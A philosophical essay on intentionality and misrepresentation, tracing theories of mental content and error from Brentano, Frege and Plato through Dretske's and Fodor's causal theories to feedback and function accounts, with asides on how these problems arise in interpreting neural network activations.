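# Intentionality and misrepresentation in minds and AI systems

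## Thoughts, their content and their objects

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Beliefs, hopes, fears and memories have it, and so do sentences, maps and road signs. The term comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the image behind it is of a mind aiming at things as an archer aims a bow. Intentionality is not specific to intentions, which are one of many kinds of mental state that are about something. Much philosophical work on intentionality concerns misrepresentation, which means representing something as being a way it is not. This is an old problem about minds, and it now also arises for AI systems, which produce, or seem to produce, false statements of their own.

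Suppose a woman walking past a field on a dark night sees a large animal by the fence and thinks it is a horse, but it is a cow. Some physical state in her, presumably a pattern of neural firing, carries the thought, and philosophers call that state the vehicle. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, characterises a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. The content of the thought is how it presents things as being, here that the animal by the fence is a horse, and it determines the conditions under which the thought is correct. The object is what the thought is about, namely the cow. The target is what she is applying her representation to on this occasion, which is also the cow.

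Object and target need separate terms because they can differ, as when someone applies a representation of one particular thing to another. A man who sees his neighbour Anna's twin sister across the street and thinks "there's Anna" is using a representation whose object is Anna, but his target is her sister. An object may also fail to exist, as when an explorer looks for the fountain of youth. In either case, there need be nothing wrong with the vehicle. A physiologist who recorded every spike in the thinker's brain would find no mistake among them, which is a large part of why error is hard to fit into a physical account of thought.

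### Objects that do not exist

Franz Brentano (1838–1917) brought intentionality into modern philosophy with his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He wanted to give psychology its own subject matter, so he proposed that mental phenomena differ from physical ones in being directed at something. A person who judges affirms or denies something, and a person who loves has something that they love, but nothing merely physical is directed at an object in this way. Later philosophers took from him the claim that all and only mental states have intentionality, though both parts of that claim are open to doubt. A pain or a spell of depression is not obviously about anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* notes that a sentence is about something without being mental.

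Brentano also wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself", and this phrase caused most of the difficulty. Taken literally, it means that the object of a thought is inside the act of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* explains that, on this reading, a person who thinks about Paris is thinking about something inside her own act, not about the city, and no two people can ever think about the same thing. But if the object is the city itself, then thoughts about Hamlet, the golden mountain or a round square have nothing to be directed at, though they seem to be directed in the same way as thoughts about Paris.

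Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that Brentano did not put objects in the mind to solve this puzzle, contrary to a popular account on which he wanted someone who thinks of a unicorn to have at least a mental unicorn to think of. In 1874 Brentano used "inexistence" to mean existence *in* the mental act, not non-existence. He then held that even light, sound and heat are appearances, signs of a reality that science never reaches, so the contrast between a real horse and Pegasus did not matter to his account. The puzzle becomes central in his appendix to the 1911 edition. There he observes that if one thing is larger than another, both must exist, but when someone thinks of something, only the thinker must exist. He suggested that thinking might be merely "quasi-relational", a term that labels this exception without explaining it. By then he also dismissed the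 literal reading of his old phrase as absurd, since it would mean that a man who promises to marry promises himself to a being in his own mind, then keeps his word by marrying a real person.

In *On the Content and Object of Presentations* (1894), Brentano's student Kazimierz Twardowski distinguished the act of thinking, its content and its object. The act is an event at a certain time. The content is the means by which the act presents its object, and it exists in the mind for as long as the act lasts. The object is what the act presents. It does not depend on the act, and it need not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski* describes the work in detail.

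Twardowski thought people confuse content and object because they call both "presented", and he explained the ambiguity by comparing it to painting. A painter who paints a landscape also paints a picture, so "a painted landscape" can mean either countryside that someone painted or the picture, which is not itself a landscape. "What she is thinking of" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the thing in the world or the content in her mind. The content exists even if the thing does not, just as a painting of a valley exists even if the painter made the valley up.

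The distinction between a thought's content and its object helps explain denials. Someone who judges that the aether (a substance that physicists once believed to fill space) does not exist cannot be rejecting an item in her own mind, because whatever is in her mind does exist. On Twardowski's account, she rejects the aether itself, by way of a content that exists. He also made the stronger claim that every thought has an object, even the thought of an oblique square, and that some of these objects do not exist. His main argument was that the name "oblique square" has a meaning and also designates something, whose existence one denies on noticing the contradiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, this will persuade only readers who already accept that every name designates something. Bertrand Russell did not accept this, and in "On Denoting" (1905) he gave a way to treat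 "Pegasus" as short for a description such as "the winged horse". To believe that Pegasus does not exist is then to believe that there is not exactly one winged horse, and this belief can be true without being about a non-existent object. Most analytic philosophers have sided with Russell on non-existent objects, which one can do while keeping the distinction between content and object.

Two contents can also share one object. Twardowski's example was Salzburg, which a person can think of as the Roman Juvavum or as the birthplace of Mozart. Gottlob Frege had made a similar point about language two years earlier, in *Sense and Reference* (1892). He takes a triangle and the lines a, b and c that join each corner to the midpoint of the opposite side. All three lines cross at one point, so "the intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" refer to the same point. But they present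 it in different ways, and it takes some geometry to discover that the point is the same. Frege called the point the reference of both phrases, and he said that the sense of each phrase contains the way it presents the point. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are likewise the same planet. A person who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, and not be irrational.

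Her belief about Hesperus is also perfectly true. A difference between an object and one way of presenting it is therefore not yet an error, since every thought presents its object in some way and leaves other ways out. (Frege and Twardowski differed over what kind of thing a content is. For Twardowski it is an item in one person's mind; for Frege a sense is something abstract, which many people can grasp.)

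### Whether a thought can be an error

If "a thought" means a content that somebody merely has in mind, a thought cannot be an error. An error requires somebody to use the content, because only then is there something for it to fit or fail to fit. Philosophers reached this answer slowly, and their mistakes along the way are instructive.

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue of about 369 BC, the young Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is true judgement, and Socrates asks how anyone could ever judge falsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* counts five puzzles in the discussion that follows. Socrates first argues that a person either knows a thing or does not. Someone who knows both Theaetetus and Socrates will not mistake one for the other, and someone who does not know one of them cannot have that one in mind to make the mistake. Socrates next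 considers whether to judge falsely is to judge what is not. He objects that what is not is nothing, and someone who judges nothing is not judging. He then considers whether a false judgement swaps one thing for another, and rejects the idea because nobody, sane or mad, ever seriously told himself that an ox must be a horse.

The woman at the fence picked out an animal as a large dark shape and judged that it was a horse. She did not tell herself that a cow was a horse. Socrates's objection works only if thinking of a cow always means thinking of it as a cow, so that a thought's object fixes its content. His next proposal begins to separate the two. He suggests that memory is like a block of wax that holds imprints of what one has met, and that a false judgement fits a present perception to the wrong imprint. That would explain the mistake about the cow, but not mistakes in arithmetic, such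 as answering eleven when asking oneself what five and seven make, because perception plays no part in them. So Socrates compares the mind to an aviary instead, where a man keeps the numbers he has learned like birds and may catch the eleven when he is after the twelve. He abandons this too, because the knowledge the man has caught would then be what makes him ignorant. The dialogue ends with no account of false judgement. In the *Sophist*, Plato found a better account of false statements. A statement names a subject and attributes something to it, so "Theaetetus flies" can be about a real man and still be false.

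René Descartes held that error lies in judgement. In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), he argued that ideas considered in themselves, without reference to anything else, cannot strictly speaking be false. Whether he imagines a goat or a chimera, it is equally true that he imagines it. He thought the usual mistake is to judge that an idea resembles something outside the mind. In the Fourth Meditation, he attributes error to the will, which can assent to more than the intellect clearly perceives.

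Descartes allowed one exception, which he called material falsity. An idea is materially false when it represents what is not a thing as if it were one. If cold is only the absence of heat, then an idea that presents cold as something real and positive is false even before anyone makes a judgement. Antoine Arnauld objected that if cold is an absence, an idea of something positive is not an idea of cold. Descartes replied that the idea is so obscure that it provides material for false judgements, which seems to put the error back in the judgement. Arnauld's objection raises a real difficulty, because if the idea's content does not connect it with cold, something else must make it an idea of cold.

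The American philosopher Josiah Royce based a metaphysics on the difficulty of explaining how a thought can be wrong about its object. In "The Possibility of Error", a chapter of *The Religious Aspect of Philosophy* (1885), he starts from the premise that error exists. Nobody can consistently deny this, because to deny it is to accuse other people of an error. On the ordinary view, an error is a judgement that fails to agree with its object. But the object of a judgement is whatever the person judging means, and to mean it he must have it in his thought. Suppose John judges something about Thomas. He cannot be wrong about Thomas as he conceives him, since that Thomas is exactly as John conceives him. Nor, it seems, can he be wrong about the real Thomas, who never enters his thought. Yet people are sometimes wrong about each other. Royce concludes that there must be a more inclusive thought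 that contains both John's judgement and the real Thomas and compares them. Since there is no end to the possible errors, he infers an infinite mind.

Few philosophers have accepted Royce's conclusion. His argument assumes that only a thought can connect a thought with a thing. William James admitted that he could not at first refute the argument, but he later rejected this assumption. He came to think that John's idea is about Thomas because it would lead John, by traceable steps, to dealings with that particular man. Any theory of error must still allow that something other than what John thinks about Thomas settles whom he is thinking about. Otherwise, John would always be right about him.

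Robert Cummins made that condition the centre of his theory. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he describes a chess program that stores each position as a matrix with an entry for every square. In an endgame, the program examines a short series of moves, for which it needs a matrix of P2, the position those moves would lead to. Instead, it constructs a matrix of a different position, P3, and rejects the line because P3 is a stalemate. The matrix represents P3 accurately and would be the right one if P3 were on the board, but the program is using it for P2. P2 is the target, and the matrix has the content that P3 satisfies. On Cummins's definition, a use of a representation is an error when the target fails to satisfy the representation's content. "Error lives in the gap between target and content", he writes, and there is a gap only if different facts determine the target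 and the content.

Cummins holds that a representation's target depends on the function of the mechanism that produces it and on the state of the world. If the function of a simple visual system is to represent the layout of its surroundings, then its target is whatever that layout is at the moment. The same representation can therefore be an error in one mechanism and not in another. Pavlov's dog hears a bell and forms a representation of food. This is not an error if the mechanism's function is to represent what to expect next, but it would be if the function were to represent the present sound.

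Cummins also separates error from falsehood. Suppose a student learns that people recognise letters more easily inside words than alone, and that the same is true of pronounceable non-words, but she remembers only the first fact. When an exam asks which statement best describes the effect, she picks the one about words, which is true but the wrong answer. A mathematician who supposes something false in order to refute it makes no error, because a falsehood was what she needed to represent. Cummins grants that one can define error in terms of falsehood if one looks at the application of a representation and not at the representation alone. Applying a horse representation to a cow has the content that this animal is a horse, which is false. His view is therefore close to Descartes's in placing the error in the use of the idea rather than in the idea itself, though for Cummins the use need not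 involve any conscious judgement or act of will.

The drawback is that the account now depends entirely on targets. Cummins speaks of the function of *representing* the position after certain moves, and a function described that way already sounds like a kind of meaning. He acknowledged that starting from error might only move the problem, like squeezing a balloon and making it bulge somewhere else.

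### Original and derived intentionality

In the chess program, a target clearly comes from the programmer, who created a variable for the current position and designed the rest of the program to read it whenever it needs that position. One might therefore object that the program's states are about chess only because people treat them that way. Philosophers express this objection by distinguishing original from derived intentionality. A state has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, and derived intentionality if its aboutness comes from users or interpreters. A road sign with the outline of a cow warns of cattle because road authorities and drivers use it that way. If the farmer sold his herd years ago, the sign is wrong, but the people who left it standing made the mistake.

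Most of those who distinguish original from derived intentionality hold that written and spoken words, like road signs, have the derived kind and human thoughts have the original kind. Jerry Fodor, who argued that people think in an inner language of mental symbols, took those symbols to be the likely bearers of original intentionality, while John Searle ties it to consciousness. Daniel Dennett accepts no sharp line between the two kinds because he holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, that original intentionality is itself the output of natural selection. The dispute matters for error because a thing with only derived intentionality seems to make no mistakes of its own. The fact that somebody designed a device explains how it came to have its states, but it doesn't settle whether those states now have content that is independent of anyone's reading of them. Cummins also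 warns against confusing what a representation means in a machine's own scheme with what it means in ours.

### Four demands on a physical theory of content

Brentano believed that no physical phenomenon is directed at anything. A physicalist about the mind has to show, in purely physical terms, that some are, a task Fred Dretske compared to baking a mental cake from physical ingredients. A theory that does this must allow for error, give states determinate content, explain meaning without presupposing it, and not count everything as a representation.

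Simple proposals tend not to explain error. Dretske began from lawful connections like the one between smoke and fire, where smoke means fire in the sense that there is no smoke without fire. On his account, a device carries information about a property if it would not be in its current state unless the property were present. But then a state that occurs without the property carries no information about it, not even false information. Letting a state mean whatever causes it does not help either. Cows on dark nights would then be part of what the woman's horse-state means, so she would have been right about the animal. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

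Content must also be more specific than the physical connections behind it. If temperature and atmospheric pressure vary together by law, a column of mercury indicates both equally, but a person can believe that it is getting warmer without having any beliefs about pressure. Similarly, "has a heart" and "has a kidney" differ in meaning even though every creature with a heart has a kidney. The distinction matters because a theory that leaves open which of two contents a state has also leaves open whether the state is in error when only one of them fits the situation.

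Cummins gives two reasons why a theory of representation should not presuppose meaning. First, "representation" is a general word for meaning, so a definition of it that relies on "means", "refers" or "true" is circular. Second, cognitive science tries to explain thinking by appeal to representations, and it would explain nothing if representation in turn depended on belief or rationality. He names Dennett's account as one that runs this risk. The second reason has less force for anyone who doubts that cognitive science must start from representation, and in that respect this requirement is more open to dispute than the requirement that a theory allow for error.

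A theory must also avoid attributing content to too many things. Fingerprints carry information about fingers, and spots carry information about diseases. A heart has a function that it can fail to perform, but it is not about anything. If correlation or function were enough for content, calling a brain state a representation would add nothing to a description of its causes and function. How strict a theory should be is a matter of judgement. Dretske was willing to credit thermometers and compasses with some degree of intentionality, but anyone who agrees with him must still explain what more a belief has.

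Whether a large language model meets these demands depends partly on how it works. The model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of a neural network and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The lists of numbers inside the network, called activations, are the natural candidates for vehicles of content. Training sets the network's weights, the many adjustable numbers that determine how one layer affects the next. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable at each point in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning by feedback adjusts them again to favour outputs that score well. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model trained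 to predict their ratings, or from an automatic check, such as a test that code must pass. Many models can also use tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software runs the search or calculation and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

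## The view that a thought means what reliably causes it

A cow caused a neural state in the woman at the fence that horses usually cause. According to causal theories of content, the state means *horse* because horses usually cause it. Dennis Stampe, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, began the modern discussion of these theories in 1977. His colleague Fred Dretske developed one at length in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Jerry Fodor proposed another in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in *A Theory of Content* (1990).

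Stampe was reacting against the older idea that a representation resembles what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the weakness of that idea with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as like Judy, and a bad photograph may not look much like either. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

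*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor 1984) points out other advantages of causation. It is part of the physical world if anything is. It runs in one direction, as representation does, whereas resemblance runs both ways. It also connects particular things, so if one tiger left a set of prints, another tiger exactly like it did not. This last point offers an answer to Royce. John can be thinking about Thomas because his idea came from dealings with Thomas himself, rather than because of anything he thinks about him.

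A causal theory also explains why thoughts are useful. If horses reliably cause a state, that state carries information about horses, and a creature whose behaviour depends on it can behave differently when a horse is there. Dretske (1983) argues in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that this kind of information existed before minds did. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in the woods whether or not anyone reads them. Information can also be selective, somewhat as beliefs are. If all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic, a state can depend lawfully on a thing's being a sphere without depending on its being plastic, and so carry information about its shape but not its material. Dretske acknowledges that this selectivity fails when a law ties the two properties together, as with temperature and pressure.

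If a thought is true when the state of affairs it represents obtains, and it represents whatever caused it, then every thought is true, because a cause has to be real to have an effect. Causal theorists therefore base meaning on what reliably causes a kind of mental state, not on what causes a single occurrence. If horses reliably cause a certain kind of state, that kind means *horse*, and an instance caused by a cow is false. The theory then faces the disjunction problem, because it needs a reason to count the horses towards the meaning and leave out the cow.

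### The disjunction problem in numbers

Suppose the woman meets 1,000 animals. Ninety are horses and ten are cows she sees at night. Her horse-state fires for these 100 and for nothing else. The table compares three things the state might mean.

| Possible meaning | Chance that it is true when the state fires | Chance that the state fires when it is true | Information the state carries about it |
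|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 90% | 100% | 0.39 bits |
| Cow at night | 10% | 100% | 0.03 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 100% | 100% | 0.47 bits |

The last column gives the mutual information, which measures how much, on average, the state reduces uncertainty about whether the thing is present. Before the state fires or stays silent, the uncertainty about whether an animal is a horse is about 0.44 bits. If the state stays silent, none of that uncertainty remains. The state fires one time in ten, and some uncertainty remains when it does, because one in ten of those animals is a cow. The average remaining uncertainty is about 0.05 bits, so the mutual information is 0.39 bits. For "horse or cow at night", the uncertainty starts at 0.47 bits and the state removes all of it.

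If a state means whatever it correlates with best, the woman's state means "horse or cow at night", and she was right about the cows all ten times. Fodor made this argument in 1984. It applies to any mistake that has a cause, because adding that cause to the state's meaning improves the correlation.

Dretske's own definition gives the same result without using averages. A signal carries the information that something is a horse only if the probability that it is a horse is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and would be less than 1 without the signal. In the example the probability is 0.9, so the state carries the information that there is a horse or a cow at night, but not that there is a horse. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought it a mistake to require a probability of 1. Dretske required it partly because, with a lower threshold, information could be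 lost along a chain of messages. If each of two links is 91% reliable, the reliability of the whole chain could fall to about 83%. He also had a reason to do with knowledge, since someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red. A threshold of 0.9 would not restore the error anyway, because the state would then carry both pieces of information, and we would still need a reason to prefer "horse".

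The numbers depend on the assumption that every cow at night fools her. Suppose she meets a hundred cows at night and only ten set off the state. The state then carries about 0.28 bits about "horse or cow at night" and still 0.39 about "horse", so it correlates better with "horse", the property we want. Roche and Sober show in *Disjunction and Distality* that several probabilistic theories can escape the disjunction problem in cases like this. But the ten cows that fooled her presumably had something in common, perhaps that they stood side-on, far off, with no moon. If only those ten cows fit that description, the state again carries 0.47 bits about "horse or cow standing side-on, far off, with no moon". We can nearly always make a mistake look reliable by describing its causes in enough detail.

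Robert Rupert's "best test" theory (1999) blocks this move by covering only terms for natural kinds, such as species and chemical elements. It says that a term in someone's inner language means the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. If the woman has met 200 cows by day and night, cows set off her horse-state 5% of the time and horses 100% of the time. "Horse or cow at night" is not a natural kind, so her horse-state cannot mean that. However, the theory doesn't cover thoughts about chairs and debts, and it can go wrong even for natural kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asking a small child which animal goes "oink, oink" may be a more efficient way to make her think of pigs than showing her one. If questions count as a linguistic kind, her thought would then mean the question.

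### The horse or its image on the retina

A horse reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the woman's retina, and the pattern sets off a chain of neural events that ends in the horse-state. The horse, the light, the retinal pattern and the earlier neural events all cause the state. The distality problem is to explain why the state means the horse, the more distant cause, and not the pattern on the retina.

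Suppose that the ninety horses and ten cows all cast a certain kind of pattern on her retina and that nothing else does. The state then carries 0.47 bits of information about the pattern, more than it carries about horses. If her state were about the pattern on her retina, she would have made no mistake at the fence, because the pattern was there. Horses cast many different patterns, depending on where they stand, and no single pattern need correlate closely with the state. But the presence of at least one of the patterns that horses cast might correlate with it better than the presence of a horse does.

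The problem is hard to avoid, because the horse's influence has to pass through the retina and can only become less reliable on the way. Roche and Sober consider eight basic theories on which content depends only on causes and probabilities, two of which are equivalent, and 240 combinations of them. They prove that some can handle the disjunction problem in at least some cases, and some can handle the distality problem, but none can handle both. Only one basic theory can ever yield the horse rather than the retina as the content. On that theory, a state means whatever is most probable when the state occurs. But "horse or cow at night" is always at least as probable as "horse", and more probable if cows at night ever set off the state, so the theory can't handle the disjunction problem.

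Roche and Sober also tried the correlation coefficient from statistics and a theory built on mutual information, but both failed the distality test. An odd formula that squares the probabilities passed both tests, but failed when they added the natural requirement that each cause make the state more likely. They do not conclude that the approach is hopeless, since there are other formulas to try. But their result gives causal theorists a reason to look beyond probabilities, as the best-known repairs all do.

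### Learning periods and normal conditions

Dretske's 1981 solution was that learning fixes a state's meaning. While a child is learning to recognise horses, a teacher makes sure she sees them clearly, so she develops a state that responds to information about horses. Later, signals that don't carry this information can also trigger the state. If a dark shape by a fence triggers it but isn't a horse, the state is false because it keeps the meaning it acquired in training.

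Fodor objects that no definite moment separates learning a concept from using it. People go on correcting their use of words and concepts for years, and the distinction between truth and falsehood should not depend on such a vague boundary. He also points out that the proposal covers only learned representations, so an innate one could never be false. The objection about timing has less force for an artificial neural network whose weights stay fixed after training, because its training ends at a definite moment.

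Fodor's main objection also applies to the network. Suppose the child saw only horses during her lessons, and the day after they end, a cow at night sets off the state. The same cow would have set it off the day before if she had seen it then, so the lessons produced a state that responds both to horses and to cows at night. Dretske cannot easily dismiss this counterfactual, because his theory relies on counterfactuals elsewhere. He holds that if someone learns the concept of water from samples of one liquid, on a planet that also has a different but indistinguishable liquid, their concept covers both.

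Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the child if she had called the cow a horse. But then the meaning of the child's thought depends on what the teacher intended to teach. An intention already has content, so the theory would explain the child's thought by means of the teacher's. A creature may also be corrected without a teacher, by suffering harm when it confuses two animals. But a theory that relies on this has moved from causes to functions, the subject of the next section.

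Another repair appeals to normal or ideal conditions. Stampe's example was tree rings. In a normal climate, a tree adds one ring a year, so its rings represent its age. If a drought or a wood-boring insect disturbs the pattern, the rings misrepresent the tree's age. Likewise, one might say that the woman's state means whatever causes it in daylight, at close range and with nothing in the way. Only horses cause it in those conditions.

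Even if this correctly says what the state means in daylight, Fodor asks why it should mean the same thing in the dark. One could just as well say that the state means "horse" by day and "horse or cow" by night. Similarly, tree rings caused by an insect would have represented the tree's age if conditions had been normal, but it does not follow that they now misrepresent it. Appealing to normal conditions also fails to rule out that the state means a pattern on the retina, since horses cast such patterns in daylight too. Some other causes that are not part of the meaning also operate in normal conditions. If someone asks the woman which animal pulls a plough, she may think of a horse, though there is none in front of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that this is a disjunction problem without a false belief, since she has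 made no mistake.

It is also hard to say which conditions are normal. A thermometer's reading depends on both the temperature and the vacuum in its tube, and everyone agrees that it represents the temperature, because that is what the instrument is for. Fodor compares it with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies slightly with the temperature of the air and of his body. Nothing about the coin determines which of these it represents and which is a background condition. Dretske also held some conditions fixed, such as the stiffness of a voltmeter's spring, and admitted that there is something "arbitrary or pragmatic" in this choice. That may be acceptable in an account of knowledge, but if the choice also settled what a thought means, the meaning would depend partly on the interests of whoever was describing the thinker.

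People with healthy brains and good eyesight form false beliefs in broad daylight, often by reasoning sensibly from misleading evidence. This is a further problem for the view that a belief means whatever causes it when the mind is working properly in ideal conditions, because the view implies that any belief formed under those conditions is true.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's later theory does without learning periods and normal conditions. His idea was that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses do not depend on mistakes. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia gives, a state S means X if it meets three conditions:

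1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If anything else, Y, actually causes S, then Ys cause S only because Xs do. Without the law connecting Xs to S, there would be no law connecting Ys to S, but the law connecting Xs to S does not depend in this way on the one connecting Ys to S.
3. This dependence holds at a given time, and does not concern which connection came first.

In the woman's case, horses cause S, so the first condition holds. Cows at night also cause S, but presumably only because they look like horses. If horses stopped causing S, cows would stop too, but if she learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still cause S. The connection with cows therefore depends on the connection with horses and not the other way round, so S means *horse* and the thought at the fence was false. The theory also deals with the question about ploughs, since that question causes S only because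 horses can.

The third condition excludes cases of conditioning. A dog learns to salivate at a bell because it already salivates at food. But once the habit exists, the bell may still make the dog salivate for a time even if food no longer does, so the dependence lies in the past. The condition also allows for people who learned in an odd way. If a boy first acquired his horse-state by looking at donkeys, that alone should not make it mean *donkey*.

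The result depends on how we imagine breaking the connection between horses and S. If the woman stops responding to the look that horses share with cows at night, both animals stop causing S, as the theory requires. But if she stays the same and horses come to be shaped like giraffes, horses stop causing S, while a cow on a dark night still causes it because the cow looks the same as before. So the cow's effect depends on her response to that look, and not directly on horses.

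This brings back the distality problem, which Fodor discussed in 1990. If all horses caused S through a single pattern on the retina, breaking the pattern's connection with S would also break the connection between horses and S. Changing how horses look would break only the horses' connection. By Fodor's conditions, S would then mean the pattern. In reality, horses cause S through many patterns, as well as sounds and smells, and none of these connections with S depends on any other. No single connection is therefore basic, so the theory gives S no meaning.

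Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised another objection in 1994. A surgeon could probably trigger S with an electrode whether or not horses had any effect on the woman, so S would fail the second condition. The same is likely true of almost any brain state, in which case the theory would apply to few real thoughts or none. Adams and Aizawa also considered jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. At that time, anything that stopped one from causing thoughts of jade would have stopped the other as well. Each mineral's ability to cause those thoughts depended on the other's, so on Fodor's conditions the thoughts were about neither mineral.

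Critics have also asked why the dependence should exist. A pattern of neural firing could have many physical causes, and it would be strange if cows could produce it only because horses can. The natural explanation is that S means *horse* and the woman mistakes the cow for a horse, but this uses the meaning of S to explain the dependence that was supposed to explain its meaning. The obvious alternative is that horses and cows cast similar patterns on the retina, which leads back to the distality problem. I know of no explanation that avoids both problems, and this seems to me the most serious objection to Fodor's theory.

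Every theory in this family has trouble explaining states that are wrong every time they occur. Angela Mendelovici describes a person who represents objects as intrinsically heavy, as if weight had nothing to do with gravity. Objects on Earth cause this state quite consistently, and it leads the person to expect that they would be just as hard to lift on the moon. Since nothing is intrinsically heavy, the state has no correct cause that could give it its meaning. Thoughts about things that don't exist raise a similar problem. A causal theorist can say that the thought of a unicorn is built from thoughts of horses and horns, which do have causes. This is less convincing for Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once believed in, unless the thought of Vulcan is a description.

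### Finding meanings inside a neural network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations inside a neural network represent. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for these researchers, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen argue that most interpretability methods run into the disjunction problem. Many of these methods look for an activation pattern that appears when, and only when, some feature is present in the input. Wentworth gives the example of a network that removes noise from images. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the network might activate its pattern for horses and turn the picture into one of a horse.

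Suppose a researcher tests such a network on 1,000 images and gets the same numbers as in the table. The pattern may be polysemantic, which means it has two meanings, or it may mean *horse* and be wrong ten times. Both hypotheses predict activity on the same hundred images, so the researcher cannot use correlation to choose between them, even with more images of the same sort. A researcher who picks the label with the best fit will choose "horse or cow at night" and record no errors.

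The researcher also cannot assume that the pattern must really mean *horse*. One reader of the dialogue commented that a network could recognise objects perfectly well with parts that each respond to a strange mixture of things, if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Another warned that the measurement may be at fault. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features. If a "cat" feature also responds to raccoons, this may be a product of the autoencoder and not of the network under study. Even if the network's own cat detector responds to raccoons, later layers may correct the error.

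Wentworth and Petersen suggest asking what training selected the pattern to do, which is an appeal to function. One commenter preferred to ask what predictions follow from the pattern. On this view, a horse-state caused by a cow is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. If the woman thinks the light is as likely to show black and white patches as a brown coat, her state may mean "horse or cow at night". But if she confidently expects a horse and the light shows a cow, she was wrong.

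This is an improvement because it can separate two hypotheses that fit the correlations equally well. But bad predictions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a mistake. A woman who correctly recognises a horse but believes that horses eat meat will make a bad prediction. Another commenter gives the opposite case, an adhesive sold as "plastic epoxy" that is not an epoxy. People who believe the label are wrong about what the adhesive is, but they use it just as they would use epoxy, so they rarely have false expectations.

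A prediction also has content that needs explaining. Suppose that the woman shines a flashlight every time her horse-state fires, and that her expectation is followed by the sight of a horse ninety times and a cow ten times. If the expectation means whatever it correlates with best, it is an expectation of seeing a horse or a cow, and nothing she sees in these cases proves it wrong. Her surprise when she sees a cow suggests that she expected a horse, but only if surprise is a sign that an expectation has failed, and a theory of content has to explain why it is.

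One could stop this regress by saying that predictions concern only future observations. A brain or a machine could then compare an expected signal with the one that arrives, and a mismatch would be a physical fact. Another commenter tentatively accepted the consequence that he has no beliefs directly about the outside world, only beliefs about how past and present observations bear on future ones. That gives up on the distality problem instead of solving it. Restricting predictions to future observations also limits what the test can show about a language model, which predicts only text. Comparing its predictions with the token that follows can reveal an error about the text, but if the text says that the cow was a horse, a model that predicts "horse" has made no such error.

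## The view that meaning comes from function and feedback

Correlations alone do not distinguish a horse-state that is sometimes wrong from an accurate state that covers horses and a few cows. Another approach is to consider what the state is for. A heart is for pumping blood, so a heart that stops pumping has failed. If the woman's horse-state is for responding to horses, it can fail too, and it failed at the fence. The difficulty is to explain, without relying on anybody's intentions, what it means for a state to have a function.

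### Purpose as feedback

An early attempt grew out of war work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) then defined behaviour as teleological, or goal-directed, when the system's distance from the goal controls what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement isn't directed towards any final condition.

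The definition covers bodies as well as machines. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, may have no obvious trouble at rest. But when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth. A machine that overcorrects each time it misses swings in the same way. In both cases the present error guides the movement, so the future does not have to act on the past.

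This gives "error" a physical meaning, but not yet the one a theory of misrepresentation needs. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when its sensor reads less than 20°C and off when the reading reaches 20°C. Suppose a hot pipe in the wall behind it keeps the sensor 2°C warmer than the room. When the room reaches 18°C, the sensor reads 20°C and the heating goes off. The difference between the setting and the reading is now zero, so the feedback has no error left to correct, but the room is 2°C too cold.

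The sensor's state is wrong by two degrees if it stands for the temperature of the room, but right if it stands for the sensor's own temperature. The circuit and its behaviour are the same either way, so feedback cannot settle which description is correct. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote of the final state "interpreted as the purpose", and with a thermostat, the people who made it and those who want a warm room do the interpreting. Its state is about the room because they use it that way, which is derived intentionality. Mistakes are also possible without feedback. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for signals from its eye to correct the movement, but it can still catch the wrong thing.

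### What a thing was kept for

Mammals have something like a thermostat in the brain, where heat-sensitive cells help to keep the body at a steady temperature. Suppose something keeps those cells 2°C warmer than the rest of a dog's body, so that the dog pants until it is too cold. Dogs have these cells because, in their ancestors, the cells were about as warm as the body around them, and responding to them kept the animals at a temperature they could survive. Although nobody designed the cells to track body temperature, this history can give them that function, as the manufacturer's wishes did for the thermostat.

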